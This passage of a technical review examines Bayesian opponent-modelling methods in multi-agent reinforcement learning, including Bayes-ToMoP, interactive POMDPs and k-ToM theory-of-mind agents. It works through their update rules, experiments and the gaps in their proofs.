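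$$q \leftarrow \frac{q\,P_{\text{self}}(r \mid \hat\jmath, \pi)}{q\,P_{\text{self}}(r \mid \hat\jmath, \pi) + (1-q)\sum_j \beta^{(0)}(j)\,P_{\text{self}}(r \mid j, \pi)}$$

In the first example, the agent won with scissors after predicting paper. The probability of this win was 0.8 if the opponent was a ToM-0 agent and 0.31 if it had a fixed policy. Starting from 0.3, $q$ therefore rises to $\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.31}$, or 0.53. The two measures develop as follows in the two examples:

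| | Confidence under the simple rule | Probability $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, after episode 1 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Correct predictions, after episode 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Wrong predictions, after episode 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Wrong predictions, after episode 2 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The largest difference is in the last row. The agent had predicted paper, played paper and won. A win was unlikely if the opponent was playing paper, because the result should have been a tie. The win is therefore strong evidence against the prediction, and $q$ falls to 0.02 while the confidence rises to 0.73. An agent that used $q$ would play paper again in the third episode and win.

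Only the weight $c_1$ is a heuristic. The integration rule needs no change, because if $c_1$ were equal to $q$, the integrated belief would be the correct probability of each opponent policy, given the two hypotheses.

However, $q$ is the probability that the opponent is a ToM-0 agent with one particular starting belief. In the second example, the opponent was a ToM-0 agent, and $q$ fell because the agent was wrong about the opponent's starting belief. To calculate the probability that an opponent is ToM-0 whatever its starting belief, the agent would have to consider many possible starting beliefs, simulate how each would develop and average the results. It would also need a probability that the opponent changes type between episodes. Without that probability, $q$ could get so close to 0 or 1 that a later change would take many episodes to detect.

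Another way to handle changing types is to change how the posterior combines evidence. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) compares the usual posterior, which multiplies the likelihoods of all the observations, with one that adds them. Addition lets an agent learn how often an opponent uses each of several types, but it can give the wrong answer when types behave alike. Suppose one type always plays A and another plays A or B with equal probability. If the opponent is always the first type, each observation of A has a likelihood of 1 under the first type and 0.5 under the second. The product posterior soon puts nearly all its probability on the first type, while the sum posterior stays at two thirds to one third.

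Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game*, include changes of type in the posterior itself. Their program plays a game in which each side picks 0 or 1, and the human wins if the choices match. In its model, the human's level of reasoning (the number of best-response steps from a naive rule) can change after every round. People may respond differently to winning and losing, so the model has separate probabilities of a change after a win and after a loss. The program estimates these probabilities together with the level.

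After any round, some levels predict the same next move. If the human has just won, for example, levels 0 and 3 agree, and so do levels 1 and 2. The human's next move can then shift the program's belief from one pair to the other, but it doesn't change the ratio within either pair. A rule that increases confidence after every win doesn't account for which levels made the same prediction. The program beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

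A middle way is to apply Bayes' rule to each observation but give recent ones more weight. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021), the agent has a model of the opponent at each of several reasoning levels. The agent weights each model by the probability that the model generated the opponent's latest action, using a moving average of earlier weights as the prior. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) covers every possible level by assuming that levels follow a Poisson distribution and inferring its mean.

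A win rate has one practical advantage over all of these. When it falls, the agent can tell that its current way of playing has stopped working, whatever the reason. A posterior is limited by its hypotheses, so if the opponent is neither ToM-0 nor stationary, $q$ may still concentrate on whichever hypothesis is less wrong.

### What the agent has to know

Bayes-ToMoP doesn't need to see the opponent's actions, except when it learns a response to a new policy. Its simulation of the opponent still requires a good deal of other information:

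| What the agent must know | What it is for | Where the agent gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's policy library | Listing the policies that the agent can predict | The designers supply it |
| The opponent's payoffs | Working out the opponent's return and which policy would suit it best | In a zero-sum game, the agent reverses its own |
| Performance models for every pairing of policies | Calculating the likelihoods in both updates | Practice matches before the contest |
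| The opponent's starting belief | Starting the first-order belief in the right place | The agent has to guess |
| The opponent's decision rule | Turning the first-order belief into a prediction | The agent assumes expected improvement |

The performance models take the most work to build. Besides soccer, Yang and colleagues use a pursuit game with 24 policies on each side, which gives 576 pairings to model. In a zero-sum game, the agent can use the same data for both players, because the opponent's probability of getting any return equals the agent's probability of getting the negative of that return.

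A guess at the opponent's starting belief will rarely be exact. Yang and colleagues mention random initial beliefs as one possible reason their agent sometimes takes longer to identify an opponent. Even a correct guess may not let the agent predict the opponent's first choice. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players know that the opponent starts out considering all three policies equally likely, the opponent's best choices are tied and it may pick any of them. The agent's first prediction will then be right only a third of the time, and a wrong prediction misdirects the first-order update.

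The opponent's decision rule matters even when the agent's first-order belief is perfect. In the earlier example, the opponent expects paper with probability 0.5 and rock with probability 0.4. It plays scissors if it uses expected improvement, but paper if it maximises expected return. An agent that wrongly assumes expected improvement will play rock to beat scissors, and lose to paper.

The first-order update also assumes that the opponent learns by plain Bayesian updating from the return alone. A BPR+ opponent that never lets a belief fall below 0.01 will shift its beliefs sooner than the simulation predicts. An opponent that observes the agent's moves, as Deep BPR+ does, may identify the agent's policy after an episode whose return gave no information about it.

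## What the Bayes-ToMoP experiments and theorem show

Yang and colleagues tested Bayes-ToMoP-1 in rock-paper-scissors, the seven-by-seven soccer game with six opponent policies, and the pursuit game thieves and hunters, averaging the results over 1,000 runs. In thieves and hunters, the hunter gains a point by reaching a goal square at the same moment as the thief and loses a point if the thief reaches one alone. The opponent has 24 policies, each approaching the four goals in a different order.

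In the simpler versions of the games, the agent learned its best responses with Q-learning. In the larger versions it used DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the return from each action. The agent then faced three kinds of opponent:

- a Bayes-ToMoP-0 opponent
- a switching opponent, which picks fixed policies at random and keeps each for 200 episodes
- a mixed opponent, which switches between fixed policies and Bayes-ToMoP-0.

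These opponents used only policies from the library. BPR+ and Bayes-Pepper behave identically under this condition, so the full paper treats them as one method. The other two methods compared were Deep BPR+ and DRON, the deep reinforcement opponent network that He and Boyd-Graber introduced in 2016. DRON trains several expert networks that each estimate the value of the agent's actions, and another network that weights the experts based on the opponent's behavior. *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents* notes that DRON needs to see the opponent's actions.

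### Win rates in soccer

| Agent | Against Bayes-ToMoP-0 | Against the switching opponent | Against the mixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-ToMoP-1 | 99.82% | 98.21% | 98.48% |
| DRON | 74.75% | 76.54% | 75.35% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.57% | 99.49% | 78.88% |
| BPR+ / Bayes-Pepper | 49.78% | 99.37% | 66.31% |

BPR+ wins only half its episodes against Bayes-ToMoP-0 because the two algorithms are the same, so neither has an advantage. Each tries to identify a policy that the other is about to abandon. Bayes-ToMoP-1 beats BPR+ almost every time because it can predict which policy BPR+ will choose next.

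Deep BPR+ also assumes that the opponent's policy is fixed, but it does better than BPR+. One likely reason is that it learns from the opponent's observed play as well as from returns, which gives it more evidence than its opponent has. DRON does slightly better than Deep BPR+ against Bayes-ToMoP-0, but it scores about 75% against every opponent. Yang and colleagues attribute this to DRON training all its experts together, which doesn't guarantee a good response to any particular opponent. The other three methods have a separately trained best response to each fixed policy.

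For BPR+ and DRON, the results against the mixed opponent (66.31% and 75.35%) exactly match a weighted average of the first two columns, with weights of two thirds and one third. This suggests that the mixed opponent used Bayes-ToMoP-0 in about two thirds of the episodes. The same weights give 99.28% for Bayes-ToMoP-1 and 80.88% for Deep BPR+, but their actual results were 0.8 and 2.0 points lower. The shortfall may come from having to detect when the opponent changes type.

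Bayes-ToMoP-1 does slightly worse than the policy-reuse methods against the switching opponent. If the agent fails to win only while it is identifying a new policy, its win rate implies that it loses or ties about 3.6 of every 200 episodes, compared with 1.3 for BPR+ and 1.0 for Deep BPR+. Yang and colleagues say the delay arises mainly because the agent has to establish that its opponent isn't reasoning about it. They consider the loss worthwhile, which is reasonable if opponents keep each policy for 200 episodes and some of them reason about the agent.

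The length of the win-rate window also affects how quickly the agent adapts. With short windows, chance results change the win rate and the agent misjudges its opponent. Yang and colleagues counted the adjustments the agent made before it gained the upper hand over Bayes-ToMoP-0, and found that the average levelled off at about 2.8 for windows longer than 35 episodes. Raising the threshold $\delta$ helped against the switching opponent, because the win rate then reached it sooner after a switch, but raising it above 0.7 brought little further gain.

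When Bayes-ToMoP-1 played against itself, it did no better than Bayes-ToMoP-0 did against itself. Each copy predicts that the other will use zero-order reasoning and prepares a response to that. If both act on their predictions, both predictions are usually wrong. Yang and colleagues cite this result as a reason to investigate higher orders.

The experiments tested Bayes-ToMoP-1 under very favourable conditions. The Bayes-ToMoP-0 opponent uses the same decision rule, policy libraries and form of Bayesian updating that Bayes-ToMoP-1 simulates. The returns are also unusually informative, because the right response wins more than 99% of the time. In a noisier game, the agent would need more episodes to identify a policy and would simulate the opponent's beliefs less reliably.

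### Detecting and learning a new policy

Bayes-ToMoP uses a simpler test for new opponent policies than BPR+ does. If its win rate over the last $h$ episodes is below the threshold $\delta$, it infers that none of its policies suits the opponent and that the opponent is therefore using a new one. A larger $h$ makes false alarms less likely but delays detection.

The threshold can't be too high, or the agent will raise an alarm against opponents it already knows. Yang and colleagues say that the upper limit is the lowest win rate among the best responses. If $v(\pi, j)$ is the win rate of policy $\pi$ against opponent policy $j$, this limit is

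$$\min_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \max_{\pi \in \Pi} v(\pi, j)$$

The printed formula instead takes the maximum over the opponent's policies and then the minimum over the agent's. The two limits can differ when one opponent policy is hard to beat. Suppose the central attack in the earlier soccer example were stronger, so that guarding the centre won 60% of episodes against it but 70% against the left attack. The limit described in words would be 0.6, while the printed formula would give 0.7. With a threshold of 0.65, an agent that had correctly identified the central attack would win 60% of its episodes and wrongly conclude that the attack was new.

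A low win rate can have other causes. When Bayes-ToMoP-1 plays against itself, each copy wins about half its episodes using policies from the library. With the threshold at 0.7, each would infer that the other had a new policy. BPR+ is less prone to this mistake because it checks whether any known policy could plausibly have produced the recent rewards.

When the agent detects a new policy, it learns a response from scratch. In the tabular games it uses R-max, which counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and adds up the rewards. Once the agent has tried an action often enough in a state, R-max uses the averages to model the game and calculate the best response. It treats unfamiliar actions as highly rewarding to encourage the agent to try them. In the deep versions, the agent uses DQN.

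The agent also needs a copy of the opponent's new policy, so it trains a neural network to predict the opponent's actions from observed states. The agent then simulates matches and fits Gaussian performance models to the results. If each side has six policies, adding one to each requires 13 new models: six for the new response against the old opponent policies, six for the old responses against the new opponent policy, and one for the two new policies against each other.

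Like BPR+, Bayes-ToMoP assumes that the opponent keeps its new policy until the agent finishes learning. A reasoning opponent has little incentive to do so, because the agent's exploration changes the results the opponent sees and may prompt it to switch again.

In the test, the opponent began with a known policy, switched to a new one at episode 200, and then kept it. In soccer, the new policy started from a different square and approached the goal from a different direction. In thieves and hunters, it approached the four goals in a new order. There are only 24 possible orders, so Yang and colleagues presumably used a smaller library for this test.

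Bayes-ToMoP-1 and BPR+ detected the change quickly and eventually learned an optimal response, at similar speeds. Bayes-Pepper failed because it considers only the policies in its library, and DRON because it has a fixed number of experts. Deep BPR+ did best because it builds on its existing responses, and Yang and colleagues suggest adding the same technique to Bayes-ToMoP. First-order beliefs did not visibly help here, as expected against an opponent with a fixed policy.

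### The detection theorem

Yang and colleagues also prove that if the opponent plays a policy from the known library, Bayes-ToMoP will identify it with probability 1 and select an optimal response.

In the proof, the evidence is the agent's average reward over recent episodes. According to the proof, this average is at least as likely under the opponent's true policy as under any other, so Bayes' rule increases the belief in the true policy at every step. A belief that keeps increasing but can't exceed 1 must approach a limit. At that limit, the update no longer changes the belief, and the proof concludes that the belief must be 1.

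One of several gaps in the argument is that, with noisy returns, the belief in the true policy doesn't increase at every step. In the three-policy soccer example, the agent was 83% sure of the central attack after three episodes. If it guards the centre again and happens to lose, its confidence falls to 64%, even though the opponent is using the central attack.

The average reward isn't always most likely under the true policy. Suppose the performance model for the true policy is a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the model for another policy is a Gaussian with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An average reward of 0 has a probability density of 0.20 under the true policy and 0.48 under the other. An agent that repeatedly updated its beliefs using this average would become certain of the wrong policy.

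Bayes-ToMoP itself updates its beliefs from the return of each episode, and a standard argument shows that this works under suitable conditions. If $u_i$ is the return in episode $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy, the log odds of the true policy $j$ against an alternative $j'$ after $t$ episodes are

$$\log\frac{\beta_t(j)}{\beta_t(j')} = \log\frac{\beta_0(j)}{\beta_0(j')} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\frac{P(u_i \mid j, \pi_i)}{P(u_i \mid j', \pi_i)}$$

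Each term in the sum is positive on average unless $\pi_i$ produces the same distribution of returns against both policies. For example, when the agent guards the centre against the central attack, the average term comparing the central attack with the right attack is $0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.7}$, or about 0.53. A loss lowers the odds in favour of the central attack, but over many episodes they grow without limit, by a factor of about $e^{0.53} \approx 1.7$ per episode.

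This version of the theorem holds only if the performance models are accurate, the starting belief in the true policy is above zero, and the agent keeps playing policies whose returns distinguish the candidates. The proof's conclusion is that the belief always increases, even though the proof includes the observation that one policy can do equally well against two opponents.

Even a correct zero-order belief doesn't guarantee that Bayes-ToMoP-1 will choose the best response, because a wrong first-order prediction can override it. The proof ignores both the first-order belief and the confidence, so it supports at most the choices of Bayes-ToMoP-0.

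The theorem also covers only opponents with a fixed policy. The opponent that motivated the algorithm keeps changing its policy in response to the agent, and only the simulations provide evidence that Bayes-ToMoP-1 can beat it.

### What the experiments left out

Yang and colleagues didn't test Bayes-ToMoP-1 against opponents that reason more deeply than it does. They also gave it accurate performance models throughout, and errors in these models could be serious. Suppose the agent's model gives guarding the centre an 80% win rate against the central attack, but the true rate is 50%. The results will look like those the agent expects from the left attack, so it will start guarding the left, which wins only 40% of the time. The agent uses the same models to simulate the opponent, so its first-order predictions could also be wrong.

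Bayes-ToMoP handles only two players, and Yang and colleagues leave larger games to future work. The number of performance models would grow quickly with more opponents. Three opponents with six policies each can combine them in 216 ways, so an agent with six policies of its own would need 1,296 models. The agent would also have to estimate what each opponent expects of the others.

Yang and colleagues also do not directly compare Bayes-ToMoP with the action-level model of de Weerd and colleagues. They say that model works only when the agent is exactly one order above its opponent. De Weerd and colleagues contradict this, reporting similar results for wider gaps, but they give no figures for those gaps, so the size of any difference is unknown.

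Because of the confidence rule, a larger gap between the agent's order and its opponent's need not matter. When a second-order agent meets a zero-order opponent, its first-order predictions soon prove right, which keeps its confidence in second-order predictions from rising. The agent therefore plays much as a first-order agent would. Yang and colleagues' criticism would apply to an agent that always trusted its highest-order prediction.

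Yang and colleagues' own evidence covers only one pairing of reasoning agents of different orders, Bayes-ToMoP-1 against Bayes-ToMoP-0. They say that, intuitively, a higher-order version could exploit any lower-order one, but the action-level results give some reason to doubt this, since fourth-order agents had little or no advantage over third-order agents. Yang and colleagues justify stopping at first-order beliefs by citing de Weerd and colleagues for the claim that deeper reasoning brings only marginal benefits. But de Weerd and colleagues found that second-order agents clearly beat first-order ones, and that the gains became marginal only beyond second order.

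### Later tests

Outside researchers included Bayes-ToMoP in the predator-prey test of Bayes-Lab. When the predators changed policy every ten episodes, Bayes-ToMoP had the lowest rewards and accuracy of all the algorithms. Even when the predators kept each policy for 12 episodes, it identified their policy only a little over 60% of the time, while BPR+ and Deep BPR+ both exceeded 70%. *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents* argues that when an opponent switches policies at random, Bayes-ToMoP needs extra interactions to find out whether the opponent is using BPR, which can take a very long time.

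This result is compatible with the soccer result. A delay of 3.6 episodes hardly matters if the opponent keeps its policy for 200 episodes, but it takes up more than a third of a ten-episode stretch. A win rate averaged over 35 episodes would also mix results against three or four different predator policies.

The test was a poor match for Bayes-ToMoP in two other ways. The prey earns 0.1 for each step without a collision and loses up to 10 points in a step with several collisions, so an episode has no clear winner. *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents* acknowledges that Bayes-ToMoP assumes the best achievable reward is always the same, which wasn't true here. Also, none of the predators reasoned about the prey's policy, so the test measured the drawbacks of a first-order belief but not its benefits.

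No later study appears to have repeated the experiment against Bayes-ToMoP-0 or tested another algorithm that tracks an opponent's beliefs about the agent's own policy library. Lee and colleagues compared BSI-PT with BPR+ and two other descendants of BPR, but not with Bayes-ToMoP. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) detects switches in the opponent's policy by tracking how badly the assumed policy predicts the opponent's observed actions. When the error grows too large, the agent changes to the response for the most probable policy. This detects a switch more directly than a falling win rate does, but it doesn't predict the next switch.

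In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation by Inferring the Opponent's Policy Selection Pattern*, Lee and Wang (2022) studied opponents that choose their policies based on their past observations. They compared learning from scratch, reasoning from experience, and a combination of the two, which worked best. An agent that learns how its opponent selects policies can anticipate a switch without working out what the opponent believes. It would be natural to compare this approach with Bayes-ToMoP-1, using Bayes-ToMoP-0 as the opponent.

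Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly gone in other directions. *Planning with Quantized Opponent Models* (Yu, Su and Lu, 2025) uses a neural network to compress possible opponent policies into a small set of types. The agent keeps a Bayesian belief over these types and uses it to plan by simulating possible continuations. The types could replace the hand-written opponent library, but the belief is still zero-order.

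*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) comes closer to the problem that Bayes-ToMoP addresses. Its agent has a library of pretrained policies, each a best response to an opponent with a particular depth of reasoning, and must choose among them without knowing the opponent's depth. Each opponent policy above the lowest level is a best response to one fixed policy of the agent. The opponent therefore doesn't revise its beliefs about the agent's policy, whereas Bayes-ToMoP-0 revises its beliefs about its rival's policy after every episode. In *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, agents update their beliefs during play and respond with whole strategies, but those beliefs are about how deeply others reason.

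*NestRL* (2026) trains agents to cooperate with people who adapt to them. At each level, the agent practises with a set of fixed partners from the level below. A learned embedding replaces explicit beliefs about what the partner believes, which avoids the computation that exact belief updates require.

The method of Sane and colleagues keeps an explicit first-order belief about the agent's hidden role. The method predicts how observers' beliefs will change over several steps and calculates how the agent's actions affect those changes. The agent can then learn to reveal or conceal its role, whichever earns more reward. Bayes-ToMoP-1 uses its first-order belief only to predict the opponent's next policy, and never chooses a policy for its effect on the opponent's later beliefs.

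## Fully Bayesian nested models

Bayes-ToMoP keeps a single estimate of what the opponent believes. A fully Bayesian agent instead assigns a probability to each belief the opponent might hold and revises those probabilities with Bayes' rule. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) shows how to do this in multi-step games with hidden states, using a model called an interactive POMDP.

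### Interactive POMDPs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that can't see the state of its environment and has to infer it from observations. In the standard example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening for a growl, which it hears from the correct side 85% of the time. With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

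An ordinary POMDP treats any other player as noise with fixed probabilities, so the agent can't learn how that player behaves. In an interactive POMDP, the agent has a joint belief over the physical state and possible models of the other player. Some models are simple rules, such as choosing every action equally often. Others, called intentional models, specify the other player's beliefs, payoffs, available actions and powers of observation, and assume that it acts optimally given these.

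Intentional models correspond to Harsanyi's types. They include the opponent's payoffs, so the agent could discover that its opponent has a side bet on rock, which de Weerd and colleagues' agents would miss.

### The belief update

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Its new belief in state $s'$ and model $m'$ is

$$b'(s', m') \propto \sum_{s,\,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a_{\text{opp}}} P(a_{\text{opp}} \mid m)\; T(s' \mid s, a, a_{\text{opp}})\; O(o \mid s', a, a_{\text{opp}}) \sum_{o_{\text{opp}}} O_{\text{opp}}(o_{\text{opp}} \mid s', a, a_{\text{opp}})\,[m \to m']$$

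The square bracket equals 1 if a player described by $m$ would be described by $m'$ after taking action $a_{\text{opp}}$ and observing $o_{\text{opp}}$, and 0 otherwise. The agent sees neither the other player's action nor its observation, so it sums over all possible values of both.

In the two-player tiger game, both players can listen or open a door. If either opens one, the tiger's position is random again on the next step. A player that listens may also hear a creak, which suggests that the other has opened a door. Suppose the agent doesn't know where the tiger is, and knows that the other player doesn't either. The agent listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. One possibility is that the tiger is on the left and the other player also heard it there:

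| Term | Meaning | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| $b(s,m)$ | The agent's old belief | 0.5 |
| $P(a_{\text{opp}} \mid m)$ | The chance that a player with these beliefs would take this action | 1, because an uninformed player listens |
| $T$ | The effect of both actions on the state | 1, because the tiger stays where it is |
| $O$ | The chance of the agent's own observation | 0.85 × 0.9, for the growl and the silence |
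| $O_{\text{opp}}$ | The chance of the other player's observation | 0.85 |
| $[m \to m']$ | The other player's own belief update | 1, for a new belief of 85% in left |

Multiplying these gives 0.325. The agent does the same for the other combinations and divides by the total, 0.45:

| | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Other player is 85% sure of left | 72% | 2% |
| Other player is 85% sure of right | 13% | 13% |

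The agent is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and about 75% sure that the other player thinks so too. The growl it heard is also evidence about the other player's belief, because both players were listening to the same tiger. If the agent kept separate beliefs about the tiger and the other player, it would miss this connection.

Summing over the opponent's actions also avoids a weakness of Bayes-ToMoP, which simulates the opponent's learning using a single predicted policy, even when that prediction was probably wrong.

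Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this agent with one that treats the other player as noise. With one step left, the two do equally well. With two steps left, the interactive agent does better because it accounts for how the other player's behavior changes as time runs out. With three, it also gains from tracking the other player's beliefs. In one case, it predicts a 97% chance that the other player will listen, while the noise model always predicts 80%.

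### What a single first-order belief leaves out

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent is equally likely to be certain that the agent will play rock or certain that it will play paper. The opponent will then play paper or scissors with equal probability. An agent that stores only the average belief (0.5 rock, 0.5 paper, 0 scissors) will calculate that paper is worth 0.5 to the opponent, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so it will always predict paper.

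This mistake happens to be harmless, because scissors is the best response to both forecasts. It can be costly when the opponent's possible beliefs differ in strength:

| What the opponent may believe (rock, paper, scissors) | Probability | Opponent's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | paper |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | scissors |
| Average: 0.24, 0.58, 0.18 | – | scissors |

An agent that uses the average expects scissors and plays rock. The opponent plays paper 60% of the time, so the agent's expected loss is 0.2 per round. If it had kept the two possibilities separate, it would have played scissors and had an expected gain of 0.6. The average gives the wrong answer because a strong but less likely belief outweighs a weak but more likely one.

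The same problem occurs in the tiger game. If the agent has no idea what the other player believes, the average of the possible beliefs is 50% for each door, and a player with that belief always listens. But with one step left, a player whose belief could be anything from 0 to 100% has a 10% chance of being sure enough to open the left door and a 10% chance of being sure enough to open the right. That leaves the 80% chance of listening in the noise model.

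A full distribution also lets the agent infer what the opponent believed from what it chose. In the first rock-paper-scissors example, if the opponent plays scissors, the agent can infer that the opponent had expected paper. Neither de Weerd and colleagues' agents nor Bayes-ToMoP makes this kind of inference.

### Finite nesting and its cost

If models of the other player can nest without limit, an agent can only approximate the belief update. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other player as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about simple or level-0 models of the other player. An agent at each higher level can use all the models from the levels below, so the calculation always reaches a model with no further nesting.

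For beliefs about how the players will act, these levels are one higher than the orders used here. A fictitious player is at level 1, because it has beliefs about a simple model of its opponent, and an agent that models a fictitious player is at level 2. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), which adds a test for deception to the framework, numbers its levels from −1, so they match the theory-of-mind count.

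Even a finite hierarchy is expensive. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three reasons:

- The agent's belief covers every combination of physical state and opponent's belief, which may be an infinite set.
- The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead.
- Nesting makes both of these problems worse.

The first problem grows quickly even in rock-paper-scissors. If probabilities can change only in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible beliefs about the three actions. A single first-order belief needs three numbers, but a full distribution over what the opponent might believe needs 66. If the opponent also has such a distribution, in steps of 0.1, it could have any of more than 800 billion, and an agent that reasoned one order deeper would need a probability for each of them.

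The agent also has to work out what each modelled player would do. If it considers at most $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem takes about as much work as solving $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level and three levels, that is about 1,000 POMDPs. Each is hard to solve, and if the game has no fixed end, no algorithm can solve every such POMDP exactly. Solutions can still be approximated with the standard method, value iteration, which repeatedly improves its estimate of each belief's value. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved that it converges for any finite level. With a discount factor of 0.9, each repetition reduces the error by at least 10%.

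In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz use a particle filter to reduce the computation needed to track nested beliefs. The filter replaces the full distribution with a limited number of samples. Each sample contains a physical state and a model of the other player, whose own nested beliefs are also represented by samples. The resulting probabilities are approximate, and the samples may miss an unlikely belief. The method does not reduce the number of possible plans.

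### Inferring how deeply the opponent reasons

An agent can avoid much of this computation by assuming that the opponent reasons in one of a few known ways, and learning which. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) applies this approach to a stag hunt in which two players take turns to move. A first-order player assumes that its partner moves at random, a second-order player assumes that its partner is first-order, and so on. A player's order is therefore the number of successive best responses, as in level-k models. The model calculates the policy for each order in advance.

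The agent learns its partner's order $k$ from the moves it sees. If every order up to a limit $K$ is equally likely at first, then

$$P(k \mid s_1, \dots, s_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, k)$$

where $s_t$ gives both players' positions at time $t$. The agent takes the most probable order and plays one order above it. Since it never considers orders above $K$, it never plays above $K+1$.

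In the simulations, each player moved along a line of 16 positions, with a rabbit at position 4 and a stag at position 12. Low-order players went for the rabbit, while high-order players cooperated to hunt the stag. A player took about 60 moves to identify a partner's fixed order, because the early moves towards the stag were also moves towards the rabbit. In another simulation, the players inferred each other's orders, and the first could use orders up to 4 and the second up to 3. Within about 20 moves, the first player had found the second's limit and was playing one order above it.

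Yoshida and colleagues also fitted the model to the choices of six people, who each played 40 rounds of a grid version with two computer partners. A model in which people infer their partner's order explained these choices better than one in which people always use the same order.

Responding only to the most probable order can cause the same kind of mistake as averaging beliefs. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent has a 40% chance of being first-order, in which case it plays rock, and a 30% chance each of being second-order and third-order, in which case it plays scissors. The agent would play paper to beat the first-order opponent, and lose 60% of the time. If it weighted all three predictions by their probabilities, it would play rock, and win 60% of the time and tie the rest.

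### The k-ToM model

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, developed a model called k-ToM in which the agents keep all the possible orders in play. The games have two actions. A 0-ToM agent assumes that its opponent chooses the first action with some probability $p$, which can drift over time. It keeps an estimate $\mu$ of the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a variance $\Sigma$ that measures its uncertainty. After each round, an approximate form of Bayes' rule gives

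$$\Sigma' = \left(\frac{1}{\Sigma + v} + p(1-p)\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu' = \mu + \Sigma'(x - p)$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the opponent chose the first action and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the agent's current forecast, and $v$ is how quickly the agent expects the opponent's behaviour to drift. If the agent starts with $\mu = 0$, $\Sigma = 1$ and $v = 0.2$ and sees the first action, its forecast of that action rises from 50% to 61%. As $v$ approaches zero, the forecast approaches the opponent's past frequencies, and the agent becomes a fictitious player.

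A 1-ToM agent assumes that its opponent is a 0-ToM agent, and infers from the opponent's choices how quickly it learns and how randomly it acts. De Weerd and colleagues' agents instead assume that the opponent learns at the same speed as they do. Agents at 2-ToM and above also have to infer their opponent's order, which they assume is lower than their own.

For example, suppose a 2-ToM agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be 0-ToM or 1-ToM. Its 0-ToM model gives the first action a probability of 0.7, and its 1-ToM model gives it 0.2. If the opponent chooses the first action, the probability that the opponent is 0-ToM rises to $0.7/0.9$, or 78%. If the two models then give the first action probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 in the next round, the agent's combined forecast is $0.78 \times 0.6 + 0.22 \times 0.3$, or about 53%.

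The resources required grow quickly here too. A k-ToM agent needs a model of a learner at every lower order, and each of those learners has its own models of the orders below it. If the agent stores every copy separately, the total number of learners, including itself, doubles with each order, from one at order 0 to 16 at order 4.

### What the k-ToM simulations found

Devaine and colleagues tested every pairing of orders 0 to 4 in two games. Hide and seek is a zero-sum game in which the seeker wins if both players choose the same place. In battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. Each match lasted 512 rounds, and the results are averages over 500 matches.

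In hide and seek, the player with the higher order always did better. A 1-ToM agent predicted a 0-ToM opponent very well, while the 0-ToM agent's predictions were almost always wrong. But the higher-order player's gains shrank as the gap between the orders widened. Agents that reason more deeply have more possible explanations to choose between, which makes their predictions less accurate.

De Weerd and colleagues found much smaller benefits beyond second-order reasoning. One possible reason is that their rock-paper-scissors agents played only 20 rounds per trial. Another is that a k-ToM agent never considers that its opponent might reason as deeply as it does. When two agents of the same order (2 or above) played hide and seek, each almost always concluded that the other was exactly one order below it, and their predictions were no better than chance. An agent that faces a deeper reasoner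 may therefore keep acting on predictions that its opponent can anticipate. De Weerd and colleagues' agents instead lose confidence in predictions that fail and return to zero-order play, which makes them harder to anticipate.

In battle of the sexes, all pairings coordinated well except pairs of 0-ToM agents and pairs of 1-ToM agents, and agents gained nothing by going beyond 2-ToM. Two 2-ToM agents succeeded because they formed different false beliefs. One decided that its partner was 0-ToM and the other that its partner was 1-ToM, so they behaved like agents of different orders.

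Devaine and colleagues then simulated evolution, in which more successful orders became more common. When all games were competitive, 4-ToM agents took over. When enough games were cooperative, the population settled into a mixture of mostly 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents. Players that always used the Nash equilibrium never survived, and simple reinforcement learners survived only when matches were very short. In a later study, *The Social Bayesian Brain*, people played against k-ToM agents.

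### Posterior probabilities and confidence weights

A posterior over orders and a heuristic confidence weight both control how much an agent relies on each prediction. A posterior depends on how strongly each order predicted the observed move. The first-order confidence of de Weerd and colleagues' agents depends only on whether the first-order prediction was right, so, like Bayes-ToMoP's confidence, it can rise after a move that doesn't help to tell the orders apart.

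When the opponent fits none of the agent's models, a posterior still has to favour one of them, but confidence weights can all fall towards zero.

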